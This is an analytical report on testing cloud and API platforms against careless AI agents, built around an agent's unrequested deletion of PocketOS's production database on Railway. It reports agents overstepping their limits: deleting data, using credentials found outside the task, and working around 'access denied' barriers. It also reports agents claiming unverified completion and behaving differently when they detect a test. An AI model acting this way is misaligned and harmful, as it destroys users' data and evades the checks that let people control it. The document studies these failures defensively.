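# Should infrastructure platforms be tested for robustness against careless AI agents?

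## What a careless agent can do to a platform

An infrastructure platform is a service that other companies build on and control through software, such as a cloud host that runs their programs, a managed database or a payment service. Until recently, most programs that sent commands to these platforms were scripts, which repeat steps an engineer wrote beforehand. AI agents now send commands too, but they choose their own steps, and some have deleted their users' data while working on harmless tasks. One remedy is to make the AI models more careful. Another is to build platforms on which a careless command does little lasting damage, and to test that this is so. Providers have long tested their systems against break-ins and outages. Whether they should also test them against careless AI agents is a newer question, which this section introduces with a database deletion in April 2026.

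### Platforms, credentials and agents

The platform in that case was Railway, a cloud host that rents out computing power and storage. It started in 2020 and had three million users by May 2026, according to Latent Space's podcast episode *Railway*. Customers can give Railway instructions through a website called the dashboard, a command-line program, or software they write that uses Railway's API. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that a platform accepts from other programs. An API call is one such command sent over the internet, such as "list my databases", "restart this server", or "delete that disk". A platform's surface is all of these ways to act on it.

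Every call that changes something carries a credential as evidence that the sender has permission. The credential is usually a token, a long string of characters that a customer generates once and stores. The token scope is the set of resources and operations that the token permits. A narrow token might allow changes to a single test server, while a broad one might allow everything its owner can do. The platform checks the string, which doesn't show who sent the call or why. Any person or program with a copy has the full scope for as long as the token remains valid.

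A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. In the Railway case, the harness was Cursor, a coding tool, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship of the AI company Anthropic. Many harnesses also support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A provider that runs an MCP server offers agents a fixed set of tools. But an agent that can run commands on a developer's computer can instead write an API call itself and attach any token it finds.

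### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Like most software companies, it keeps two copies of its system: production, which customers use, and staging, where developers try out changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match what another part of the system required. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

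The agent needed a token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then used curl, a common program for sending web requests, to make a single call to Railway's API. The call named the operation `volumeDelete` and gave the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. The volume held the production database, but nothing in the call marked it as production or staging. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, and PocketOS could no longer see the volume's backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

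The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway did eventually recover it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery time at two days. The deletion therefore disrupted business for some days and created a good deal of manual work for Crane and PocketOS's clients. The loss would have been permanent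 if the only copies of the data had been the ones PocketOS could see.

Crane's post dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The post, published on Saturday 25 April, says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* give the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", which cannot be right because the 25th was a Saturday.

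### Where the founder and the provider disagree

Railway replied on 29 April with a post on its blog, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms the call and prints the same command, but the two accounts disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway did not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has the unrestricted access of a computer's administrator account. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already choose among several levels. An account token gives access to everything its owner can access, a workspace token covers one team's workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. Outside applications that act on a user's behalf can also use OAuth, a sign-in method that lets the user approve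 specific permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token-creation screens had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Railway has the stronger case on whether tokens can be limited by environment and resource, but Crane has a better one on operations, which may matter more for this accident. A writer at The Daily WTF, a site about programming mishaps, went through Railway's token creation and found no way to restrict what a token could do inside its environment. The writer concluded that a production token for changing domain settings could also delete production volumes. Even with the narrowest token that could manage PocketOS's live domains, the agent could have made the same call if the database was in the same environment, as databases usually are. A staging-only token would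 have blocked the call, but couldn't have managed live domains. Customers had raised the issue before, including pascal, who started a thread about restricted-scope API keys on Railway's forum about two years earlier.

The dispute over backups is harder to settle because the two sides describe different things. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and cited a line from the company's documentation, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". That line was still among the caveats on Railway's *Backups* page in December 2026. Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable in the UI", and that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has configured any backups. The recovery supports the claim that a usable copy survived somewhere, but it doesn't show whether the backups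 PocketOS had been counting on were intact all along or Railway used the offsite copies.

That weekend, PocketOS could not tell from the screen whether its backups were hidden or erased, and it began rebuilding records as though the data were gone. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers might reconstruct losses that involve AI, describes the episode as a layered failure in which the agent could reach a token with broad powers and a single action could take out both production and its backups. That seems a fair description of what a customer could see and use, even if Railway held another copy that customers could not reach.

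### An undo window on one door only

The case is useful for thinking about tests because Railway had already built the protection that PocketOS lacked. A soft delete hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can restore it. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard got a soft delete, with a 48-hour window and a restoration link by email. The feature existed by roughly the end of 2024, when ddsna complained in a forum thread about having to wait out the 48 hours because deleted volumes still counted towards a limit. Deletions through the API had no such window, even though Railway says in its *Public API* documentation that its dashboard runs on the same API that it offers customers.

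Railway's staff already knew this eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked the company's forum for help. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer had used `volumeDelete` on the wrong one, which held the production data. The customer wrote in the first person and mentioned no agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard: "The GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." (GraphQL is the query language for calls to Railway's API.) The employee added, correctly, that the API documentation gave fair notice. The 14 April version of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes the operation in one sentence: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

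The same exchange casts some doubt on the disaster backups as a safety net. antjanlaban had asked for any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure, and the employee answered that the deletion was permanent. Two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same call. Railway may also have helped the first customer through another channel, since the employee referred to a duplicate thread. But a copy that the provider may be able to retrieve after some days is much weaker protection than a restore button.

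There had also been a warning about the backups, months before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny explained that the team often wiped test volumes and feared wiping production one day, "only to discover backups are gone too". tlonny was advised to copy the data somewhere outside Railway.

After the incident, Railway quickly made volume deletions through its API reversible. *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), its changelog entry of 1 May, announced that Railway would now soft-delete these volumes for 48 hours, so that neither a runaway script nor "an overeager agent" could destroy data with one request. Abdelwahab reported that Railway had also delayed the deletion of backups. When sungkhum asked the forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether anything had changed, the answer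 was that API deletions now had a grace period, which dashboard deletions had already had for some time.

Railway changed its tokens less. Abdelwahab promised to revisit the screens where customers create them, and by August 2026 Railway was telling developers to choose the token with the narrowest access that would do the job. In December its documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, with no way to issue an ordinary token limited to domain settings.

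Abdelwahab also pointed agents towards Railway's MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser, picks the workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and leaves no long-lived token on disk. The server offers only predefined tools, which limits the operations an agent can request but does not ensure that it picks the right one for the right volume. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong. The PocketOS agent did not use the MCP server, although Railway had promoted it the day before. It used what Abdelwahab calls a legacy endpoint, which Railway's own guide still presented as an ordinary example that month.

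The repair also protects less than a customer might assume. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume, and learned from the reply that the grace period protects deleted volumes but not wiped ones. Another customer lost a database to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, an SQL command that erases a whole group of tables and whatever depends on them. The command runs inside the database and leaves the volume in place, so Railway's volume safeguards don't apply. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad accepted the explanation but objected that the company's post about PocketOS had suggested wider protection. An agent can wipe a volume or drop a schema as easily as it can call `volumeDelete`.

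### Careless clients, and two ways of testing

An agent client is an AI model, with the software around it, that calls a platform on its own initiative while pursuing a task. A careless client is an agent client with no hostile aim that guesses, skips checks, retries blindly or uses permissions its task does not need. The PocketOS agent was careless in at least two ways. It used a token meant for other work, and it deleted a volume without finding out what the volume held. Blind retrying played no part in that incident, but the definition includes it because repeating a call that has already succeeded may carry out the change twice, as Railway's API documentation warns.

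Crane's post bases the charge of carelessness largely on the agent's own words. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". The writer at The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked for a confession will generate a plausible one from whatever rules and events are in its context, and that the result is not a record of why it acted. The objection is sound, but the task, the origin of the token and the single call are enough to establish that the agent was careless. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification also records the intent as unintentional and files the case under "lack of capability or robustness". Researchers have started to study such conduct as "overeager" behaviour, which is the subject of *SNARE* (2026).

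On 20 October 2026, an intruder broke into Railway's systems, chained several exploits together, moved from one system to the next and decrypted stored settings belonging to as many as 100,000 customer workspaces (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). A hostile client like this one looks for flaws in the controls, but the careless client in April did not bypass any controls. Its token was genuine, its request was well formed, and the API did what its documentation promised. Abdelwahab describes this arrangement as a contract in which a client authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. Scripts had relied on that contract for years. A security test that looks for ways around the controls could pass such a platform, because its access controls did not fail.

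Some defences help against both careless and malicious clients. A thief with PocketOS's token could have sent the same call, and a narrower token would have limited the thief too. But a careless client usually doesn't deliberately evade defences, so modest measures such as a two-day undo window can be very effective against it.

One could run two different experiments on a case like this. A model evaluation holds the environment fixed and measures how the AI model behaves. The evaluator would build an imitation of PocketOS's staging system, leave a token in an unrelated file, give the agent its task many times and count how often it deletes the volume. The resulting rate applies only to that model with that harness and those instructions. A platform evaluation holds the clients fixed and measures what harm the platform lets them do. The evaluator would send the agent's delete call with a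 token created for domain work, then record whether the platform accepts it, whether the owner can reverse it and for how long, and what happens to the backups. This result can change when the API changes, but not when a new model is released.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, observe that agent-safety benchmarks mostly vary the model and keep the environment the same. In part of their own study, they instead scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting far too many rows, and ran them against four database systems with no AI model involved, so any difference in the damage had to come from the databases and their settings. They also compare the PocketOS accident with two earlier ones. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes, and in February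 2026 a coding agent working for the online school DataTalks.Club destroyed a database on Amazon's cloud along with its automated snapshots. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

Railway also had evals, which are tests of how an AI system behaves. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered the first public alarm with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Cooper did not specify which evals, but the only ones in Abdelwahab's account are for Railway's own assistant, the Railway Agent, whose destructive operations wait for a user's review. If Cooper meant those, they could all have passed on the day of the deletion, because they tested Railway's agent on the path Railway had designed for it, and someone else's agent did the damage using a token and curl.

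A test of the platform would almost certainly have found the fault beforehand. The test needs no AI. A tester would create a throwaway volume, delete it once through the dashboard and once through the API, and try to restore it each time. The mismatch would have appeared on the first run. But the employee who answered antjanlaban on the forum could already describe the mismatch exactly, and the documentation stated its consequence. Railway seems to have lacked a rule that made the mismatch count as a failure, for instance that no single call, made with a token issued for other work, may cause a loss the customer cannot undo. A platform evaluation would have to supply that rule along with the measurement, and somebody at the provider would have to be answerable for a failing result. Whether customers and regulators should expect this of providers depends partly on how much of the blame belongs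 to Railway, to PocketOS and to the makers of the agent, which is disputed.

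## Deciding whether the platform needs its own test

Railway, PocketOS and the makers of the agent could each have prevented the April deletion, so a provider may reasonably ask why it should do extra testing. AI developers already test their models for destructive behaviour, and customers decide which tokens their agents can reach. The best argument for a separate platform test is that some failures come from the interface and can't be removed by improving the model. That argument applies to fewer failures than it first seems to, so the case for testing also depends on who can limit the remaining damage and what that would require.

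### When two situations look the same

Suppose an agent asks a payment API to charge a customer $40, and the request times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the platform received the request. If the request was lost, the agent should send it again, but if the platform took the money and only the reply was lost, a second request would charge the customer twice.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) calls this operational ambiguity, which occurs when two situations need different next steps but look identical through the interface. The payment API is "callable" because the agent can find the right operation and write a valid request, but it is not fully "operable" because the agent can't tell what to do once something goes wrong.

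The formal definition needs two pieces of notation. A history, h, is everything that has happened so far, including events on the platform that the client can't see. Γ(h) is what the interface shows the client after that history, and A(h) is the set of next actions that would be safe and would follow the task's rules. The interface is ambiguous if there are two histories, h and h′, for which

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

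The first condition means that the client sees the same thing in both cases. The second means that no single action is safe in both.

It follows that no model can guarantee the right step. A model chooses based on what it has observed, so if the histories produce the same observations, it makes the same choice after each, and that choice must be wrong after at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. A model that retries with probability p is right with probability p if the charge failed and at most 1 − p if the charge went through, so in at least one of these cases it is right no more than half the time.

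A more capable model can still do better on average. If 95 in 100 timeouts on this API happen before any money moves, a model with that figure can always retry and be right 95% of the time. But it can't do better than that without more information, and in the other 5% of cases the customer pays twice.

Wang describes two ways for a platform to handle the ambiguity. It can give the client more information, such as a status page for each request, so that the client can tell the two histories apart. Or it can make one action safe in both cases by supporting idempotency keys. The client attaches an identifier to the request and reuses it when retrying, and the platform carries out the request only once, however often it arrives. The agent can then retry safely without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

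The definition is strict, which limits what the argument can prove. If the payment API offers an up-to-date list of recent charges, then "check the list first" is safe after both histories, and the ambiguity is gone. An agent that retries without checking has made an ordinary mistake, which a better model could avoid. Stopping to ask the user may also be safe in both cases, if the task allows it, though it leaves the job unfinished. The PocketOS deletion was an ordinary mistake, since the agent could have looked up what the volume held before deleting it. The ambiguity came afterwards and affected the company's staff, who could not tell whether the backups were hidden or erased and needed to know which to choose the next step.

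### An experiment that changes only the interface

Wang built AFT-Bench to measure how much the interface matters. AFT stands for Agent-First Tooling, the paper's name for a set of interface features meant for agents. Most benchmarks for tool-using agents compare models in a given environment. AFT-Bench instead runs each task with and without a particular interface feature, keeping the model, starting data and fault the same.

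The harness creates faults at fixed points in the platform's work. To imitate a lost reply, for example, it lets the simulated platform accept a request, make the change and write a reply, and then discards the reply. It scores each run by what happened to the data, not by what the agent reports. An agent gets credit for correctly refusing to act, for instance when someone has withdrawn its permission in the meantime. Wang first ran the tasks with a fixed program instead of a model, froze the design, and then ran them with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the three models on six groups of tasks produced 2,385 rows of results.

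| Fault | Feature added to the interface | Average improvement, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection breaks during an operation | Client can resume the same operation | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| Agent's software loses its record of the operation | Platform keeps a durable record | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| Reply lost after the change took effect | Repeated requests count once | 56.9 fewer duplicates | 37.5 to 76.4 |
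| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | Platform rejects outdated or unauthorised changes | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| Reply misreports the outcome | Client can verify the outcome | 27.8 fewer wrong completion claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The two perfect scores were almost guaranteed, because an agent that has no way to resume an interrupted operation will not resume it. The results for duplicates and unsafe changes are more informative, because the interface made a large difference even though a model could have avoided some of those errors by itself.

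The benefit varies by model, however. Being able to verify the outcome cut wrong completion claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported its results cautiously enough to avoid these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained less than the other two from protection against duplicates. These differences support the view that better models will make some platform protections unnecessary, but a provider whose customers use all three models would still need them.

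AFT-Bench can't show how often these failures happen in practice. Wang chose faults that would put each feature to use, so the 56.9 points apply to cases where a reply has already gone missing. Most of the services were synthetic, though a smaller replication used SQLite, a real database program. That replication recorded nine duplicates and three unsafe changes with the weaker interfaces and none with the stronger ones. The effect is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the simulator, but SQLite is very different from a payment network. Wang, an independent researcher working alone, fixed the analysis plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly. The study is good evidence that interface design can cause or prevent harm with the model held constant, but a provider can't use it to estimate how much harm its own interface causes.

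### What AI developers already test

With each major model, AI companies publish a system card, a report that includes safety test results. Several recent cards include direct tests of accidental destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, such as email, project management and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, so the models had many chances to act on the wrong one. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and made an unauthorised transaction in 38.0%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0.0% and 6.8%.

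By default, OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. With this policy, none of the four models OpenAI compared took a destructive action, and Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%. The tasks were designed to be hard, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

Another test in the same card resembles the PocketOS incident, which began when a credential didn't work. OpenAI started each run just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and recorded whether the model respected the barrier or looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the results suggest that an error message alone won't reliably stop an agent that has another route.

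Anthropic runs two tests for "destructive or reckless actions". One uses a synthetic backend, and the other resamples recorded sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals suggested that the model represented the actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

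These are serious tests that a provider could not easily reproduce, but they leave out several things it needs to know. The first is how its own platform behaves. In a model evaluation, the tester decides what a delete command does and whether anyone can undo it, so the test won't include an old API operation that skips the undo window unless someone thinks to add it. The resulting rate counts destructive actions, and an action that the owner can reverse in a minute may count the same as one that ends a business.

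The tests also tend to leave out operational ambiguity. OpenAI notes that each of its workplace tasks can be completed safely. That's sensible for testing a model, since it would be unfair to mark a model down for failing an impossible task. But a provider couldn't infer from a perfect score how the same model would fare on an interface with no safe way to complete the task.

Models may also behave differently outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. A scripted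 test of a platform avoids this problem because the platform handles a delete call the same way in a test account as in a customer's account, provided the two have the same settings.

A model with a measured failure rate of 0.0% may still cause rare accidents. If it completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A large platform might receive 1,000 delete commands from agents in a day.

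### A platform does not choose its clients

An AI developer tests its own models, usually with its own harness and instructions, but a platform has to handle any agent with a valid token. That agent could be running on the latest flagship model, a year-old model that nobody has updated, or a small free model on somebody's laptop. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Luna caused an unintended outcome in 19.7% of cases without the confirmation policy, almost six times Astra's rate of 3.4%. The spread across all developers is presumably wider than between these two models from the same company. A customer who builds their own harness may also leave out any similar policy.

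The mix of clients changes quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A provider that relied on model evaluations would have to follow every release from every developer and still wouldn't know which models its customers were using, since an access token doesn't identify the model using it. The least careful client a platform is likely to have is therefore a better benchmark than the best one.

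No platform can be safe against a customer who gives full administrator access to a program that picks commands at random, so a provider has to decide which mistakes are common enough to plan for. The weakest model on the market may not be the right one to test against if hardly any customers give it access to production systems.

### The Kiro outage and "user error"

A provider might answer that a customer who sets up permissions wrongly is at fault. Amazon took roughly this position after an outage at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, resolve an issue without their intervention. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, for 13 hours. Employees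 said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and said no customers had contacted it about the event. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the region was one of two in mainland China, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes the setting. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

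The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Financial Times reported an earlier one involving another Amazon tool, and quoted Amazon as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are compatible if the earlier incident disrupted only internal systems, as its first response implied. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes both versions of the December outage, with no verdict on which is correct.

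Amazon's account supports testing the platform even if it is entirely right. Amazon mainly argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". If so, the weakness was in the permissions and would have existed whichever client was used. A platform evaluation is designed to find this kind of weakness. The tester takes the role that the engineer held, sends the delete command in a copy of the system, and sees whether anything stops it. Amazon's own remedy also changed the platform side, by introducing mandatory peer review for production access, which protects against careless people as well as careless agents.

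Testing for human error, as good providers already do, may not be enough to prepare a platform for agents. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and if agents and people make the same mistakes at the same rate, the same tests could cover both. Much of what a platform evaluation checks would help people too. But agents make it easier for a customer to send many commands without anyone reading them. They also go straight to parts of the API that most people never touch and use the dashboard least, so a provider that tests only its dashboard will miss much of what agents do.

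The Kiro case is less useful for deciding how to divide responsibility between separate companies. Amazon ran the platform, employed the engineer and made the agent, so it suffered the outage whichever of the three was to blame. A provider doesn't have the same incentive to prevent failures when the lost data belongs to a customer.

### Leaving the checks to the caller

Many programmers responded to the PocketOS story by pointing out that an API is meant for machines. Nobody is at a keyboard to answer "Are you sure?", so any confirmation prompt belongs in the program that calls the API. They have a good point about these prompts. If an API required the word DELETE in every delete request, an agent would read the documentation and include the word.

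But many useful checks don't need a person to be present. A platform can keep deleted data for two days, ignore a repeated payment request, or refuse to delete a database until a separate call has turned off its deletion protection. It can also answer a delete request with a list of what would be deleted and a code valid only for that deletion. An agent trying to finish its task may simply turn off the deletion protection, much as GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways around barriers. Keeping the data for two days is a stronger measure because it works even if the agent never notices a problem.

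Another weakness of checks in the caller is that they cover only that caller. PocketOS's agent could send its command with curl, so the confirmation steps in Railway's dashboard made no difference. The platform is the only place every command must pass through.

A more principled version of the argument comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argued that some functions can work completely only with information that the programs at the two ends of a connection have. Building these functions into the network may improve performance but can't replace the checks at the ends. For example, a network can discard a message it has delivered twice, but if a user gives up waiting and sends a new request, the network treats the two requests as different messages. By the same reasoning, a provider might argue that it should carry out valid commands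 and leave judgement to the customer's software.

However, the platform is one of the ends of the connection, not part of the middle. It holds the data and records whether a charge went through, which the agent may have no way of finding out. So under the end-to-end argument, the platform has a job of its own. Preventing duplicates requires both ends to cooperate, since the client has to reuse the key and the platform has to recognise it.

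A platform test can reasonably measure how much is lost when a customer or their agent makes a mistake, and how long the loss can be reversed. It shouldn't fail a platform for every unwanted deletion, because only the customer knows whether a deletion is intended. The same command might be a disaster on Friday and a routine clean-up on Monday, and the platform can't tell which from a valid request.

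### Would safer platforms make people careless?

If customers know they can undo a deletion, they may give their agents broader tokens and stop reviewing commands. Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit of American safety rules. Later research has been more favorable to safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for instance, found in 2003 that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

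Driving is only a loose analogy, since a driver who takes more risks could be killed, while a developer may lose only some data. Some customers will probably relax, but the platform would end up no safer only if they made enough extra mistakes of the kind an undo window can't repair. A more specific danger is that customers will misjudge what the protection covers. After Railway extended its undo window, at least two customers discovered that it didn't cover the way they had lost their data. A published test result could reduce that risk by showing which operations are reversible, while a vague promise of safety could increase it.

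### Will better models solve the problem?

OpenAI's models have become more careful. Without the confirmation policy, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If every client were as careful as Astra, platforms would have far fewer accidents to handle.

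Still, newer models have not always been more careful. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly below the earlier Mythos Preview on overall alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. OpenAI also reported that Astra, despite its better scores, sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed.

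Better models may also change how people use agents. A team that has watched an agent work for months without an accident will probably trust it with production, where mistakes do more harm. So accidents could become less frequent but more severe on average. Whether total harm rises or falls then depends partly on how much damage the platform lets a single command do.

Operational ambiguity remains however capable the model is. If a platform offers no way to check whether a payment went through and no safe way to repeat it, even a perfect client will sometimes duplicate payments or leave jobs unfinished.

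### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Legal scholars' standard approach to a dispute like this one comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society doesn't pay for more expensive ones. The idea doesn't depend on who made the mistake or what the law currently requires.

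The platform can clearly prevent some harms more cheaply than its customers can. A 48-hour undo window for deletions is one example. If disk storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte volume for two more days costs about 67 cents. If a mistaken deletion costs the customer $10,000, the window pays for itself as long as at least one deletion in about 15,000 is a mistake. These figures are illustrative and leave out the engineering work, but a provider does that work once for all its customers, and Railway needed only a week to extend its existing window to the API. Otherwise, each customer would have to build its own system for intercepting delete commands.

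Delayed deletion can also be a problem for a customer who has a good reason to want data gone immediately, such as a promise to erase someone's personal information. A provider can handle most such cases by offering immediate deletion as a separate operation that needs a stronger permission, although this adds complexity.

Responsibility for token scope is harder to assign. Customers are in the best position to choose narrow permissions because they know what each token is for, but they can choose only from what the platform offers. PocketOS could easily have kept the token out of a file that its agent could read, but it could not have created a Railway token restricted to managing domains, because Railway didn't offer one. The platform is therefore the party that can most easily prevent the harm until it offers narrower tokens, and after that it is mostly the customer. Customers are also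 best placed to keep an independent copy of their most important data, since they know which data they can't do without.

AI developers have a similar advantage in preventing agents from guessing and working around barriers. Training a model to check what a volume contains before deleting it improves that model's behaviour on every platform, just as an undo window protects a platform against every model. If a mistake is common to all platforms, a handful of large developers may be able to fix it with less work than thousands of API providers.

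The principle therefore places responsibility on different parties for different harms. For duplicate payments it doesn't identify a single party, because the precaution requires action by both the platform and the customer. Excusing everyone except the cheapest avoider would also be a mistake, because customers would have little reason to look after their tokens if providers had to cover every loss. When both parties can take precautions, economists usually recommend holding each to a reasonable standard, which here would mean a tested platform and a customer who uses its protections.

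The provider's one advantage in all these cases is information. A customer typically learns that an API deletion is permanent when it happens to them. A provider sees the support requests of everyone on its platform, and Railway's staff had explained the same gap to another customer before PocketOS ran into it. A provider can also test its own API without risking anyone's data, and change the API if the test fails. That's a good reason to make the provider responsible for finding out what a careless client could do, even where the customer or the AI developer would be better able to prevent it. To run such a test, the provider first needs to know which mistakes agents make, and its support queue will contain only some of them.

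## Turning recorded incidents into test cases

Public accounts of accidents can fill some of the gaps in a provider's support queue. Developers have described hundreds of losses involving AI agents in bug reports, forum posts and news stories, and several groups now collect them. Most of these accounts mainly describe what the agent did. To write a test, an evaluator also needs to know which credential the agent held, which call it sent, how the platform responded, and whether the owner could undo the result.

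### Three collections

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, give the fullest account of their method. They gathered 16,586 issues from the public bug trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, leaving 789 candidates. Three people then read these, removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 failures that happened during everyday work, with no attacker involved.

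An issue could receive several labels. In 221 of the 547 issues, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 134 it deleted or overwrote something without authorisation, in 100 it got around an access control, and in 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. The researchers rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity.

They also counted 48 incidents with a financial loss. They attribute most of these to overprovisioning, which means renting more computing capacity than a task needs, but they labeled only two incidents that way, so the cause of most of the 48 is unclear. In one of the two, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a development database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400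 bill for what should have cost about $30. A budget alert on new projects might have caught this in the first month.

Many of the 547 failures have no lesson for a cloud provider. In one rated critical, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code from a developer's project during an eight-hour session, which no database host could have prevented. An evaluator has to read the issues and keep the ones in which a call reached a platform.

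Halamish and Tokarev (2026) draw on a wider range of sources in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They work for Cyera, which sells data-security software. They collected 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026, sorted them with an AI model, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did damage without any outside attacker. Deletion was the most common kind of real-world damage, with 65 cases.

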